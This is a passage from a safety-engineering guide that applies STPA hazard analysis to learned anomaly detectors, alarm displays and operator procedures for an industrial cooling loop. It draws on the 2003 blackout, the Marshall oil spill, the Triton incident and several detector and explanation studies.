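The operator cannot see this cause of silence, because the detector runs, its scores are up to date and a test alert arrives on time. The engineers who retrain the detector have to provide the safeguard, and they need to store the test recordings separately from the archive so that the same error or intruder does not corrupt both.

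### The 2003 blackout

The best-documented case of operators trusting silent alarms is the North American blackout of 14 August 2003, which cut off power to 50 million people in eight US states and Canada, according to The Register (2004). The official investigation, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, found no evidence that malicious actors, worms or viruses contributed. The failed software, at the Ohio utility FirstEnergy, was a conventional alarm system that reported when equipment changed state or passed a set limit, not a learned detector.

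| Time | Grid and computers | Control room |
|---|---|---|
| 14:14 | Last valid alarm arrives, and the alarm software fails soon afterwards | Operators receive no notice of the failure |
| 14:27 | A major line disconnects and reconnects | The neighbouring utility AEP phones at 14:32, but FirstEnergy's operators have no alarm for it |
| 14:41–14:54 | The main alarm server fails, then its backup | Automatic pages go to IT staff, who do not tell the operators |
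| 15:05 | First major line is lost | Operators do not know |
| 15:19 | | AEP phones again, and an operator replies that without an alarm he sees no problem |
| 15:32 | Second major line is lost | Within minutes, power plants report voltage spikes and other disturbances |
| 15:41 | Third major line is lost | At 15:42 an operator tells IT staff that nothing seems to be updating |
| 16:06 | A fourth line disconnects and the blackout spreads | |

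The operators took 88 minutes to recognise that something was wrong with their computers. For the first 51 of those minutes the grid was still within its limits, and they were right to leave customers connected. Three major lines then failed in 36 minutes, but the alarm list looked the same as before.

Most of the control system was still collecting accurate data. The operators could have found the lost lines by going through the individual displays, but they did not know they needed to. They discounted outside reports that contradicted their picture of the grid, and one operator suggested that the trouble was "somebody else's problem". In STPA terms, the unsafe control action was failing to disconnect some customers while lines were overloaded. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force calculated that cutting 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before the fourth line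 failed could have averted the blackout. It also warned that by 15:46, four minutes after the operator spoke to IT staff, it may already have been too late.

At 15:08 IT staff restarted the server, saw that every expected process was running and believed that they had fixed the problem. The alarms were still frozen, and nobody checked with the control room. Some of the paper charts had also failed, but their pens kept drawing the last valid value as a misleading flat line. A check on the cooling-loop detector should therefore confirm that the program is running, that its scores are recent and that it can still produce an alert from unusual readings.

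MISO, the regional body that coordinated reliability, received signals about the lost lines as changes in circuit breakers. Staff had to look up the breakers to find out which line was affected, and they missed the signals. In a hazard analysis, this counts as an undelivered alert because the people who could have acted on it never received it in a usable form.

A later grid standard, *TOP-010-1*, addresses alarm failures that go unannounced. British Columbia's version requires transmission operators to have a monitor that notifies control-room staff when the alarm processor fails, and to keep evidence of that monitor. This requirement may not cover a learned detector, which may run as a separate program outside the alarm processor. A site should therefore write an equivalent requirement for the detector.

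### How a good record can reduce checking

FirstEnergy's alarms had failed before, and one employee told investigators that their failure on the day of the blackout did not surprise him. The blackout therefore does not show operators lulled by a reliable system. The operators knew that alarms sometimes fail, but they still did not recognise that these alarms had failed that afternoon.

A detector's success at catching faults in a worn pump is little evidence of how it would respond to falsified readings, but that success could still lead operators to trust its silence more. Suppose an operator walks to the gauge once a shift for 250 shifts, which takes about 17 hours in total, and finds normal flow every time. If the detector has also caught every pump fault in that period, the operator may think it sensible to stop the walks and save the time.

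Once the operator stops comparing the dashboard with the gauge, fewer misses are discovered, so the detector appears to have become more reliable.

The drone experiment by Wickens, Dixon and colleagues supports the idea that people check less when a monitor does not miss faults, but it did not follow operators through years of good results. A loss scenario should therefore label "the operator no longer reads the gauge" as "assumed" until the station has counted how often operators walk to the gauge. The station could also show operators a few recorded faults that the detector missed in testing, so that they do not judge its reliability only by the misses they happen to discover.

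### Rewriting a weak scenario

A first draft of the cooling-loop scenario might read: "Operator fails to notice loss of cooling flow." This fits every version described above but omits what the operator believed and why. It would likely lead to a reminder to be vigilant, and no test could show whether the reminder had worked.

*August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), a report by NERC, the organisation that oversees grid reliability in North America, attributed the causes of the blackout to decisions, actions and failures to act by people and organisations. It did not accept "the alarm processor failed" as a cause. An analyst should likewise look beyond the operator's mistake, because somebody also decided what the control room would display and who would hear about a fault.

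A stronger version of the scenario is:

> The operator does not shut down the generator within ten minutes of losing cooling flow because they believe water is still flowing. The dashboard shows 100 litres a second and the detector raises no alert, since both use network readings that an intruder has replaced with earlier ones. The control room has no flow indication from outside the network.

The last sentence leads to a constraint: "While the generator is running, a flow switch wired directly to the control room shall sound an alarm within 30 seconds of the flow falling below 60 litres a second." The 60 is invented, so the plant's engineers would have to supply the real limit. To test the constraint, they could feed recordings of normal operation to the dashboard and detector during a planned outage, reduce the real flow with the switch set as if the generator were running, and time the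 alarm.

The analyst also has to check the new alarm against the second hazard, a needless shutdown, because flow switches can fail. An operator who hears the alarm after 30 seconds can walk to the gauge and back within another four minutes. That leaves more than five minutes to shut the generator down if the flow really has stopped, so a faulty switch need not interrupt the station's output.

This constraint protects the generator no matter which of the five causes has silenced the detector, so it is a better first purchase than a more sensitive model. A grid operator responsible for hundreds of substations may not be able to afford a separately wired indication at each one, and would then depend more on the other four constraints.

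## Writing scenarios in which operators dismiss a noisy detector

A detector's alert may do nothing to protect the generator if the operator has good reason to think it is false. The loss scenario should name the harmless cause the operator suspected, explain why it seemed likely, and identify a reading that would have shown that the operator was wrong.

### A true alert that looks like the false ones

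Suppose maintenance staff fitted a new pump to the cooling loop six months ago. It delivers 100 litres a second at a slightly lower speed than the old pump. Engineers trained the detector on the old pump and have not retrained it, so it raises about three false alerts a day, most of which clear within five minutes. The operators have seen about 540 of them. Walking to the gauge each time would have taken 36 hours in total, and the gauge would always have shown normal flow. When an alert appears, they assume the new pump has caused another false alert.

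An intruder makes the flow sensor read too high, so the controller slows the pump and the real flow almost stops. Half a minute later the detector raises an alert, because the pump speed does not fit the reported flow. The operator gives the alert the usual five minutes to clear. It doesn't, so the operator walks to the gauge and gets back nine and a half minutes after the flow was lost. That leaves 30 seconds to shut the generator down, which a phone call on the way would use up. The analyst therefore doesn't have to assume that the operator ignored the alert, because waiting as usual is almost enough to wreck the generator.

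Another operator might attribute the alarm to a faulty flow sensor and dismiss it. The controller relies on the same sensor, so this operator has identified a dangerous fault and taken it as a reason not to act.

It is also risky to conclude that all is well because an alert has cleared. Some detectors predict each reading partly from recent ones. If the abnormal readings last long enough, the predictions may start to match them, and the alert will clear while the flow is still lost.

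### The Marshall pipeline spill

In July 2010, control-room staff at the pipeline company Enbridge explained away true alarms for 17 hours while a ruptured pipeline leaked oil near Marshall, Michigan. *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012), the US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, gives the sequence in detail. The leak-detection software used a hydraulic model of the pipeline to calculate the expected flow and pressure, then compared them with meter readings. It did not use machine learning, and nobody had attacked the pipeline.

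The pipe burst at 5:58 p.m., in the last minute of a planned shutdown. Pressure alarms arrived almost at once, and a severe leak alarm followed within five minutes. A leak-alarm analyst attributed it to column separation, a pocket of vapour in a pipe that is not completely full. The alarm then cleared, as leak alarms did whenever the flow stopped, and the operators were no longer concerned. The next shift's leader told investigators that nobody had mentioned the alarm.

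At 4:04 the next morning the new shift restarted the pumps. More leak alarms appeared, and a second analyst gave the same explanation. The operator told a colleague that either the line had drained or it was leaking. After nearly an hour the shift leader stopped the pumps. Oil had been entering the line at about 396,000 gallons an hour, but the terminal at the far end had received only 71,062 gallons. The staff restarted the pumps at 7:20 and ran them for another half hour. After shutting the line down, the operator said that "something about this feels wrong". The two restarts accounted for 81% of the 843,444 gallons spilled. In STPA terms, the operator gave an unsafe command by starting the pumps while the pipe was ruptured.

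The analysts' explanation was hard to disprove from the alarms alone, because a rupture and column separation produce similar signs. Oil escaping through a rupture even leaves a void that the software indicates as column separation. Other evidence could have distinguished the two. Column separation usually occurs where a pipeline crosses high ground, but the land near Marshall is fairly flat. The missing oil also far exceeded the 10% difference that one of Enbridge's procedures treated as a confirmed leak.

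Enbridge's terms for alarms made the diagnosis worse. Under their written guidance, analysts were supposed to report that the software was unreliable during column separation and leave the decision about starting the line to the operator. But control-room staff expected to hear that an alarm was "valid" or "false", and the analyst on the second shift told the shift leader that it was false. "False" suggests there is no leak, whereas an operator who hears that an alarm is unreliable still doesn't know whether there is one. Staff also needed a manager's approval to restart the line after a valid alarm, but not after a false one.

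The staff had also learned to expect false alarms from other pipelines. The second analyst told investigators that column separation caused three of the five calls in a typical shift. Kuprewicz, a pipeline expert quoted in Inside Climate News' *Enbridge Restarted Ruptured Oil Pipeline —Twice*, said 99 in 100 leak alarms are false, though this is an impression, not a count. But Enbridge recorded only three column-separation alarms on the ruptured line in the previous year, none near the break. A hazard analysis should count false alerts separately for each piece of equipment, because an average for the whole control room can make a rare alarm look routine.

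Enbridge already had a safeguard against this mistake. In 1991 its staff had attributed the alarms from another rupture to column separation and instrument error, and had pumped oil into the broken pipe for more than an hour. The company then required operators to shut down a line if they could not explain abnormal readings within ten minutes. At Marshall, the shift leader used a draft procedure in which the ten minutes began only after the estimated time needed to refill the pipe. That estimate assumed that column separation was the right explanation, so the misdiagnosis delayed the time limit meant to guard against it.

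The staff who dismissed the alarms also took the lack of phone calls as evidence against a rupture. A regional manager doubted that the pipe had ruptured because "we haven't had any phone calls". Residents had been reporting a smell since the previous evening, but they had called 911, and nobody passed the reports on to Enbridge. The pipeline staff learned of the spill when a gas company worker phoned at 11:17 a.m.

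The accident is strong evidence that experienced people can explain away true alarms for hours, and good evidence of the conditions that helped them do so. One accident does not show how often operators make this mistake, and investigators who know that a pipe has burst can easily overstate how obvious the rupture was. The NTSB considered it natural for the staff to assume column separation, since ruptures were rare and leak alarms were common during startups and shutdowns.

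In the cooling loop, "operator ignores alert" would leave out all of these conditions. A more useful scenario is:

> The operator does not shut down the generator within ten minutes of losing cooling flow because they believe the new pump has caused another false alert. The dashboard shows normal flow and a slow pump, as it does during every false alert. The operator does not know how slowly the new pump normally runs and has no flow reading from outside the network.

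This scenario leads to a constraint on the engineers as well as the operator: "Engineers shall retrain and retest the detector within seven days of any change to the pump." The seven-day limit is invented. Until the engineers have done this, the operators need to know which alerts the new pump can explain. For example, the new pump might run 5% slower than the old one, but that would not explain a pump running at less than half its usual speed.

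### Noise that an attacker finds or provokes

The intruder in the scenario above did not cause the 540 false alerts, which the engineers could have prevented by retraining the detector. Operators could have dismissed an alert about a worn sensor or a blocked pipe as easily as one about the attack. Removing this kind of noise therefore improves safety even if no one attacks the station.

Cary and Cebul warn that an attacker who can falsify the data reaching a machine-learning detector could create false alarms that make operators less sensitive to a real attack. They describe this as a possibility and do not report a case. For the hazard analysis, it is another reason an operator might distrust an alert.

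In both cases, the operator would probably believe that the detector is always wrong. But if an intruder had altered the readings, the detector was right to flag them, even though the water was flowing normally. The operator would walk to the gauge, see normal flow and record a false alert, and nobody would ask why the readings had been abnormal. The system lacks a review of alerts that have no known cause. A useful constraint would be to record "process normal, cause unknown" separately from "false", and to require a security specialist to examine any run of unknown-cause alerts.

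### The first Triton shutdown

In June 2017 the Triton malware caused a safety controller to shut down part of a refinery in Saudi Arabia, but engineers attributed the shutdown to a mechanical fault and the refinery resumed work after seven days, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Case Study* (2022). The intruders kept their access for another two months. On 4 August six safety controllers shut the plant down for ten days, which cost an estimated $938,000 in lost revenue.

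Julian Gutmanis, who investigated the August shutdown, said the June inquiry had included a mechanical and engineering analysis but no cybersecurity analysis (CyberScoop, *Trisis investigator says Saudi plant outage could have been prevented*, 2019). Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues (2022), in *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study*, add that the plant consulted security specialists only after repeated failures. They recommend training operators to recognise possible attacks when dealing with system faults.

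Accounts differ on who made the diagnosis. In Dark Reading's *Triton/Trisis Attack Was More Widespread Than Publicly Known* (2019), Gutmanis says the controller's manufacturer, Schneider Electric, examined the equipment and blamed a mechanical failure. Schneider replied that its staff had not been on site, and that the refinery had removed the main processors and sent them to a laboratory in California, where tests found no fault. E&E News reports that Schneider's specialists did run tests at the refinery.

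If Schneider's account is correct, the tests should have made an equipment fault seem less likely, because they found nothing wrong with the equipment. The refinery had followed a reasonable routine for a broken part, but Schneider said that disconnecting the processors from power had cleared their memory, so nobody could tell afterwards whether an attack had caused the shutdown. An analyst could derive a constraint from this: "Staff shall copy a tripped controller's memory before disconnecting its power."

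Triton is weaker evidence about noisy detectors than Marshall is. The safety controller was not a learned detector, and none of these accounts describes earlier false shutdowns that had taught staff to expect another. The case supports a different explanation for dismissal, that people looking for a broken part may not consider an attack. This can delay the right diagnosis even if the alarm has never been wrong.

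### How a noisy detector becomes a silent one

Operators may stop dismissing alerts because they no longer receive them. Supervisors complain about the noise, and engineers respond by raising the threshold, removing a troublesome reading or sending the alerts elsewhere. Each change may seem reasonable at the time.

The invented figures below are for three successive changes that engineers make to the cooling-loop detector. The engineers could measure the effect on detection by replaying recordings of 20 known faults and counting how many raise an alert that reaches the operator in time.

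| Change, added to those above it | False alerts reaching the operator in 30 days | Known faults that alert the operator in time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86 | 14 of 20 |
| Threshold raised | 17 | 9 of 20 |
| Pump speed removed from the detector's inputs | 6 | 4 of 20 |
| Remaining alerts sent to a maintenance inbox | 0 | 0 of 20 |

The first two changes cut false alerts by 93%. This would look like a success in a monthly report that counted only false alerts, but the detection rate for known faults had fallen from 70% to 20%. The detector also no longer receives the pump speed, which exposed the false flow sensor in the earlier scenario. After the last change, the detector still works, but its alerts go to an inbox that may go unread. Steidl and colleagues interviewed software staff, some of whom had stopped reading such emails.

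Raising the threshold may still have been a good decision. Suppose that operators act in time on 30% of alerts when 86 a month are false, 80% when 17 are false and 90% when six are false. These percentages are assumptions, although experiments support the direction of the effect. The operators would then act in time on about four of the 20 known faults before any change, seven after the threshold was raised and between three and four after the pump speed was also removed. Raising the threshold helps because the operators take the remaining alerts more seriously, but removing the pump speed causes more missed faults than their improved response makes up for. The analyst can see this only by considering both the number of faults detected and the operators' response.

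Alert records can also mislead the engineers who set the detector's threshold. An alert that an operator closes as "false" after ten seconds counts the same as one closed after a check of the gauge. The dismissed alerts then help to justify a higher threshold, even if some were genuine. If engineers retrain the detector on every period that operators marked as normal, it may learn to treat a dismissed attack as normal operation. To prevent this, the log should record whether anyone investigated each alert.

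Operators who don't know about the changes may notice that the detector has become quieter and assume that the engineers have improved it. They may then start to rely on it again just as it has stopped detecting most faults.

### Putting the people who change the detector into the control structure

An analyst can include this process by treating the detector engineer as a controller and the detector, which gives the operator feedback, as the process the engineer controls. The engineer's control actions are setting the threshold, choosing the inputs, suppressing alerts and routing messages. If IT staff control the message routing, they need their own box and arrow in the diagram. The diagram should also show the operations manager, who may set a target for false alerts, above the engineer. This use of the control structure is inferred from STPA, not taken from a published study of learned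 detectors.

| How the command is unsafe | Detector engineer's unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| Given | Engineer raises the threshold so far that a loss of flow raises no alert within six minutes |
| Withheld | Engineer does not retrain the detector when a new pump is causing frequent false alerts |
| Mistimed | Engineer updates the detector's inputs only after the station has restarted with different equipment |
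| Held too long | Engineer leaves alerts suppressed after maintenance staff have replaced the faulty sensor |

All four can lead to an overheated generator if cooling flow is lost and the operator either receives no alert or dismisses one. The second can also lead to a needless loss of power if an operator acts on a false alert.

The leak software at Marshall shows why the table should include commands that come too late as well as harmful ones. Before the first restart, staff had closed the valves at a pumping station, so the software no longer had the right pressures for that part of the line. An analyst had to override them by hand, but finished only around the time the restart ended. Meanwhile, the mismatch produced extra signs of column separation, which seemed to support the wrong diagnosis. Staff had also disabled a pressure reading at a terminal three days before the rupture and restored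 it four hours after it. The leak alarm still sounded, so this probably did not delay the diagnosis, but it shows that people other than the operators were changing what the software could detect.

The engineer's process model can be wrong in the same ways as the operator's. An engineer may believe that a higher threshold removes only false alerts, because complaints and monthly counts are the only feedback. The diagram lacks an arrow for reporting how many known faults the detector still catches. A suitable constraint would be "The engineer shall replay the known-fault recordings before any change to the threshold, inputs or routing, and shall tell the operators which faults no longer raise an alert." The manager should receive the same results, because a target based only on false alerts rewards the engineer for making the detector less sensitive.

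### Obeying a false alert

After an operator dismisses an alert and damage results, managers may well want a rule such as "The operator shall shut down the generator whenever the detector raises an alert." This rule would have saved the generator in the scenario with the false flow sensor. But the new pump can produce a similar alert when the water is flowing normally, and an operator who follows the rule will then shut down a healthy generator, which is the needless shutdown in the cooling-loop table.

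At three false alerts a day, the rule would cause nearly 1,100 needless shutdowns a year. A station that took eight hours to restart would hardly run at all. Even one false alert a week would mean 52 needless shutdowns a year, perhaps to protect against a loss of flow that happens once in ten years. If several stations used the same supplier's detector and a faulty update made all the detectors raise alerts at once, the rule would disconnect the stations together, which could contribute to a blackout.

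The shutdowns could also make the detector noisier, because each one leads to a start-up, when false alerts may be more frequent. The manager would then have a strong reason to ask for a higher threshold. The detector could end up seldom raising alerts, although the rule was intended to make operators take them seriously.

The Triton shutdowns are not examples of this error, because no operator had to decide whether to believe an alert. According to the charges summarised in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*, the malware caused a fault and the safety systems shut the refinery down automatically.

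A milder rule might require the operator to check the mechanical gauge before closing any alert. But on a busy shift, an operator who has found normal flow hundreds of times may record a check without making it. That is an assumption, but the station should look for skipped checks before relying on the rule.

A better constraint would prevent the operator from dismissing an alert but would not require a shutdown for every alert: "Within four minutes of an alert, the operator shall obtain a flow indication from outside the network, and shall shut down the generator if the indication is low or unavailable." The separately wired flow switch can provide the indication in seconds, and four minutes is long enough to walk to the gauge and back. If neither the switch nor the gauge is available for one alert in 200, the rule would cause five or six needless shutdowns a year at the present rate of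 false alerts. The rule protects the generator only if the alert comes within the first six minutes of lost flow and the operator shuts down as soon as the four minutes are up.

The four-minute limit should apply even when the operator is sure of the cause. At Marshall, the staff had a time limit for unexplained readings but did not apply it because they thought they had an explanation.

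## Setting requirements for the alarm display

In many of these scenarios, the display looks the same in two situations that the operator needs to tell apart. For example, the alarm list is empty both when the detector has found nothing and when it has stopped. A display constraint should require such situations to look different.

### From a false belief to a pass condition

The analyst takes a false belief from a scenario and writes the true situation beside it. For example, the operator may believe the detector is still scoring when it has stopped. If the display would look the same in both cases, the constraint must require an indication that changes soon enough for the operator to act. Engineers test this by deliberately creating the true situation and timing the change. The analyst then asks how the new indication could itself be wrong, because it is also feedback in the control structure.

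This procedure is an inference from STPA, and the details in the table are invented for the cooling loop.

| False belief | Display constraint | Pass condition | How it can still fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It is still scoring" | Panel shall show "not working" unless the latest score is under a minute old and a test fault raised an alert in the past hour | Engineers stop the program, and the panel changes within a minute | An intruder falsifies the panel |
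| "These readings are current" | Panel shall show the age of the oldest reading in use | Engineers hold back one reading for two minutes, and the panel marks it as old | Old readings arrive with new times |
| "It would catch any loss of flow" | Panel shall show the operating mode and the known faults that the detector misses in it | Engineers start the loop and then disconnect a sensor, and the panel changes both times | The mode signal is false |
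| "This is another false alert" | Panel shall show how unusual the readings are, and "cause unknown" until someone confirms a cause | Engineers play 20 recorded attacks, and the panel names no harmless cause | Operators ignore the lower grades |
| "Its alerts are always false" | Panel shall count an alert as false only after an investigation | Engineers close ten test alerts unchecked, and the count stays the same | Operators record checks they did not make |
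| "Water is flowing normally" | A lamp wired to the flow switch shall sit beside the dashboard's flow reading | Engineers show normal flow on the dashboard while real flow is low, and the lamp lights within 30 seconds | The switch sticks, or an upgrade moves its signal onto the network |

A display can do little about the belief that nobody would attack a small station, which is a matter for briefings.

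### Is the detector working, and on what?

A health light that stays green until a fault message turns it off will stay green if the program crashes before sending the message. The first constraint avoids this by making "not working" the default status. The hourly test fault reveals when the program still produces scores but can no longer raise an alert.

*TOP-010-1* allows a grid operator to include a system specification in its evidence that it has an alarm monitor. A specification only describes what the monitor should do, so a site should also test the monitor by stopping the detector and checking whether the panel shows that it has stopped.

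An intruder who controls the panel's computer can make the panel show that the detector is working when it is not. Running the health check on a separate computer makes this harder, but an accurate status light could still mislead operators, because during a replay attack the detector runs normally on false readings. The light should therefore be labelled "detector scoring", not "plant normal". Even with that label, a green light might make operators more willing to rely on the absence of alarms, and the station would need to check whether it does.

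The panel should also show when engineers last trained the detector. In the scenario with the new pump, an operator who read "trained before the current pump was fitted" would know why false alerts had become common, but could not conclude that the next alert was false.

The coverage display should list only what engineers have tested at this plant, because software that works at one site can fail badly at another. In *Attributing Sensor Deviations to Degradation, Weather, or Attack in Oilfield Digital Twins*, Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Abed (2026) simulated an oil site with four wells and 15 instruments, and built software to label each deviation as a failing instrument, an effect of the weather or an attack. At the original site, the software scored 0.82 out of 1 for correct labels and raised 0.027 false alarms a day. When they applied it unchanged to another simulated site, the score fell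 to 0.15 and false alarms rose to 0.55 a day. Refitting its physical model to 60 three-day recordings of normal operation at the new site brought the score back to 0.83. Real sites probably differ more than these two, which shared the same underlying equations.

### Graded alerts and named causes

A graded display could show how far the score is above or below the alert threshold. The students in the nuclear microworld experiment did better with three alarm states than with two. *XAI for Anomaly Analysis by Power Plant Operators*, by Dix, Koltermann and colleagues, reports that one operator interviewed at a German power plant suggested a threshold line on the anomaly chart. The threshold could also be adjustable, since some operators want earlier warnings than others.

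If operators could adjust the alarm threshold, one shift could silence the detector for the next. A safer constraint would let operators add an earlier caution but never raise the threshold above the engineers' setting. The grade for a high score should be labelled "very unusual" rather than "attack likely", which may be inaccurate. The lowest grade should not be labelled "safe", because a replay attack can score low.

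Having the software name the cause as well is risky, because it can detect an attack without recognising it as one. In a simulation by Aljumaily and colleagues, the software detected every attack at the original site, with a median delay of 1.7 hours, but labelled only 42% of them as attacks when the alarm sounded and 73% six hours later. When the attacker knew the physical model, the software detected the attack in 45% of episodes and almost never labelled it as an attack.

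Aljumaily and colleagues also assigned a cost to each wrong response, with a missed attack costing the most. Acting on the most likely label had an average cost of 8.8, about twice the 4.3 for sending every alarm to the security team. Letting the software send doubtful cases to an analyst reduced the average to 3.2. The costs were illustrative, but a policy with analyst review had the lowest cost in 134 of the 144 combinations of costs and attack rates they tried. The simulator made some faults and attacks almost identical, so the 42% might not hold elsewhere.

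The generator overheats in ten minutes, so a better label that takes six hours would come too late. The cooling-loop panel should show "cause unknown" and direct the operator to the flow lamp. If the display at Marshall had shown column separation as the cause, the staff would have had another reason to dismiss the leak alarm.

### One alarm list or two

A site can put the detector's alerts on the ordinary alarm list or on a separate security screen. One reason to use the ordinary list is that the operator has to stop the generator whether an intruder or a worn sensor caused the false reading. Operators may also leave a security screen unread, as Nunes and colleagues' specialists said safety engineers may do with intrusion alerts. Finally, sorting alerts by cause requires the software to identify the cause when the alarm sounds, which may be when it is hardest to identify.

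Separate lists keep a noisy detector's alarms from burying the process alarms. They also avoid the identical formats that misled the operator in Thron and colleagues' example. The power-plant operators in the study by Dix and colleagues could imagine a separate screen, or one they could call up when needed, because their existing screens were full.

However, an extra panel adds work. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety*, describe experiments in a simulated formaldehyde plant. Several participants did not immediately notice the AI system's suggestions. Others tried to follow the suggestions and the on-screen procedures together, thought the two conflicted, and stopped using the AI support. One participant pressed the emergency shutdown while trying to close a window, because both buttons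 were blue. In the cooling loop, that slip would cause a needless shutdown.

A reasonable compromise is to divide the information by who needs it. The ordinary list would carry one line, such as "Pump too slow for reported flow: check flow lamp", and the security screen would hold the network details. In a simulated alarm flood, operators should find that line within a minute and handle the other alarms as quickly as they do without it. The line should stay on the operator's list until the operator has checked the flow, even if a security analyst closes the alert first.

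### What operators thought of explanations

To help operators diagnose the problem, designers often add an explanation to the alert, usually a ranking of the readings by how much each contributed to it. An explanation helps diagnosis if operators find the cause sooner or more often with it than without it. If it only raises their confidence, they will also be more confident when the alert or the named cause is wrong. Asking operators whether an explanation helped does not distinguish better diagnosis from higher confidence.

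Dix and colleagues relied on such ratings in a joint study by ABB and the power company LEAG. They built a dashboard using ten years of records from a 900-megawatt unit at LEAG's Boxberg plant. In September 2023 they presented it to operators at a training centre and interviewed five of them for about 15 minutes each. The five, who ranged from trainees to people with decades of experience, rated each part of the dashboard from 0 to 4.

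All five gave their highest rating to a chart of how much each sensor contributed to an anomaly, because it would show where to send a field operator. Most also gave the top rating to a graph of the actual reading beside the model's estimate of the normal value. They also valued a list of related alarms, because searching for the relevant ones took time. This surprised the researchers, since the control system already showed every alarm.

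The operators worried that "chronic dissenters" might use the reject button on every alert, which would lead the software to stop showing genuine anomalies. The fifth constraint in the table therefore requires the software to ignore rejections that nobody investigated.

The dashboard worked on exported records, not on a live plant, and the operators did not have to use it to diagnose a fault. The study is good evidence of what these five people wanted to see, but it does not show that the dashboard would help them find the cause of a fault.

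Researchers at Bristol added explanations to alerts about a water system. According to Communications of the ACM's *Detecting/Explaining Industrial Hacks*, they combined two detectors, which together flagged 40 of the 41 attacks in the SWaT data, and tried four methods of explaining the alerts. In a University of Bristol statement, one of the researchers says the explanations give operators clear insights and "enhanced confidence". The team was also developing a score for the explanations' "perceived correctness". Neither account describes a test in which operators diagnosed faults with and without the explanations, and the detection results are evidence only about the detectors.

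### Whether the explanation names the right sensor

The contribution chart that the LEAG operators liked best adds up each sensor's reconstruction error, the gap between the actual reading and the model's version of it. *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection* (Fung, Zeng and Bauer, 2024) tested a similar calculation on attacks, using five detectors and 156 manipulations of sensors and actuators (such as valves and pumps) from two water testbeds and the Tennessee Eastman simulation. With the three neural detectors, the manipulated sensor or actuator ranked first in 24% to 39% of detected cases and in the top ten in 66% to 72%. The two statistical detectors did worse. More elaborate methods, including the widely used SHAP, generally did no better at the moment of detection.

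Earlier reports seemed more encouraging, but one was based on ten attacks and another on two. *ASTRO* (2026) presents a SHAP chart of a single attack period as confirmation that its model located the attack, but a method that usually fails could also succeed once.

A likely reason for these failures is that other equipment responds to the attack, so its readings become abnormal too. For example, when the cooling loop's flow sensor reads too high, it is the pump speed that looks abnormal. A chart that names the pump may send the operator to the wrong equipment, or seem to confirm that the new pump has caused another false alert. A better chart would show that the pump speed and the reported flow are inconsistent.

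Some newer methods account for such relationships. Avdalović, Khoury and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Network Security Management in Water Systems using FM-based Attack Attribution*, score sensors and actuators individually and in pairs, and report an average improvement of about 20% over two older methods on attacks that manipulate several parts. Mishra, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection*, replace one sensor's readings with readings from similar normal periods and measure how far the anomaly score falls.

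On the SWaT data, the better version of this method placed an average of 54% of the true causes among its first three names and 69% among its first ten. A standard form of SHAP placed 5.5% among its first three, close to the roughly 5.9% expected from picking three of the 51 sensors and actuators at random. An operator who checked only the new method's first three names would still miss nearly half of the causes on average.

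Fung and colleagues got their best results by combining three methods and computing the ranking 25 to 50 seconds after detection. A display should therefore mark the first ranking as provisional and update it, although the operator may already have sent someone to the wrong place by the time the update appears.

Fung and colleagues also asked seven practitioners, mostly in security roles, to rate hypothetical rankings from 1 to 5. They conclude that practitioners prefer lists of 10 to 20 names, but the longer lists in the survey usually omitted the true cause less often. When a five-name list and a 20-name list each omitted it 10% of the time, the shorter list scored 4.1 and the longer one 3.1. The sample is too small to be strong evidence, but these scores suggest that the practitioners wanted fewer omissions rather than longer lists.

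For the cooling loop, which has only four readings, a useful constraint would be: "Each alert shall show which readings disagree and one check that does not use the network." To pass, the display should help operators diagnose more recorded faults correctly with the explanation than without it. Operators should also still make the independent check when engineers deliberately supply a wrong explanation, because a convincing explanation can make them more confident without making their diagnosis more accurate.

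### Picking out unexpected alarms

Machine learning can also sort the alarms a plant already has. In an older nuclear control room, an emergency reactor shutdown might set off 20 to 30 alarms across several panels. An upgraded room may show 150 to 200 on one screen, most of them normal consequences of the shutdown. Researchers at Norway's Halden Reactor Project, working for Idaho National Laboratory, tried to pick out the alarms that were not. Langstrand, Nguyen and McDonald (2019), in *Develop and Document a State-Based Alarm System for a Nuclear Power Plant*, built a first version from 11 simulator runs. Langstrand, McDonald and Nguyen (2020) continued the work with 20 runs in a second report of the same title.

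The 2020 software takes about ten seconds of readings from 655 process signals and predicts which of 751 alarms should be on. It then compares its predictions with the actual alarms and marks large differences as unexpected. It did poorly in early tests, recognising only 42 of 80 expected alarms in one run. In the final tests, it wrongly marked six of the 40 alarms in a routine shutdown as unexpected. In a simulated coolant leak that led to an emergency shutdown, it marked 36 of 105 alarms as unexpected, including early ones that pointed to the leak.

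This shows that software can shorten the list in a few simulated situations similar to those used to train it. No crew used the software to handle an incident, so the result does not show that it helps operators diagnose faults faster. The pandemic and limited access to the simulator prevented a planned comparison with a list prepared by a human expert.

Two former operators of the plant the simulator is based on reviewed the work and found too little detail to judge whether the approach was viable. They noted that in a simulated steam-line break, 89 alarms remained on the screen and did not quickly reveal the cause. Some unexpected alarms came only from consequences of the break, such as valves closing automatically. The operators also recommended showing the software's results on a separate monitor and leaving the normal display unchanged.

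In the Marshall spill, the pipe burst during a planned shutdown, so software trained on ordinary shutdowns might have marked the true alarms as expected and hidden them. Langstrand and colleagues saw a small version of this problem in the steam-line test, where the software accepted one new alarm because that alarm had been normal earlier in the shutdown. False readings could cause the same error, since the software uses readings to predict which alarms to expect.

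A station that adopts such software should therefore require every alarm to stay visible on the ordinary list, even when the software marks it as expected. Engineers could test this by simulating a real loss of flow during a planned stop and checking that its alarms still appear there. Under this requirement, the ordinary list would be as long as before, and an operator who watched only the shorter list could still miss a genuine alarm.

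## Setting requirements for procedures, training and staffing

A working flow lamp displayed beside a false reading protects the generator only if somebody looks at the lamp, knows what to do and has permission to do it. As with displays, the analyst derives constraints on people from loss scenarios. The analyst must also estimate how long each task takes and who is free to do it, because operators will skip a check that doesn't fit into the shift. The rules and times below are invented for the cooling loop, with one operator on a 12-hour shift.

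### Checks when there is no alert

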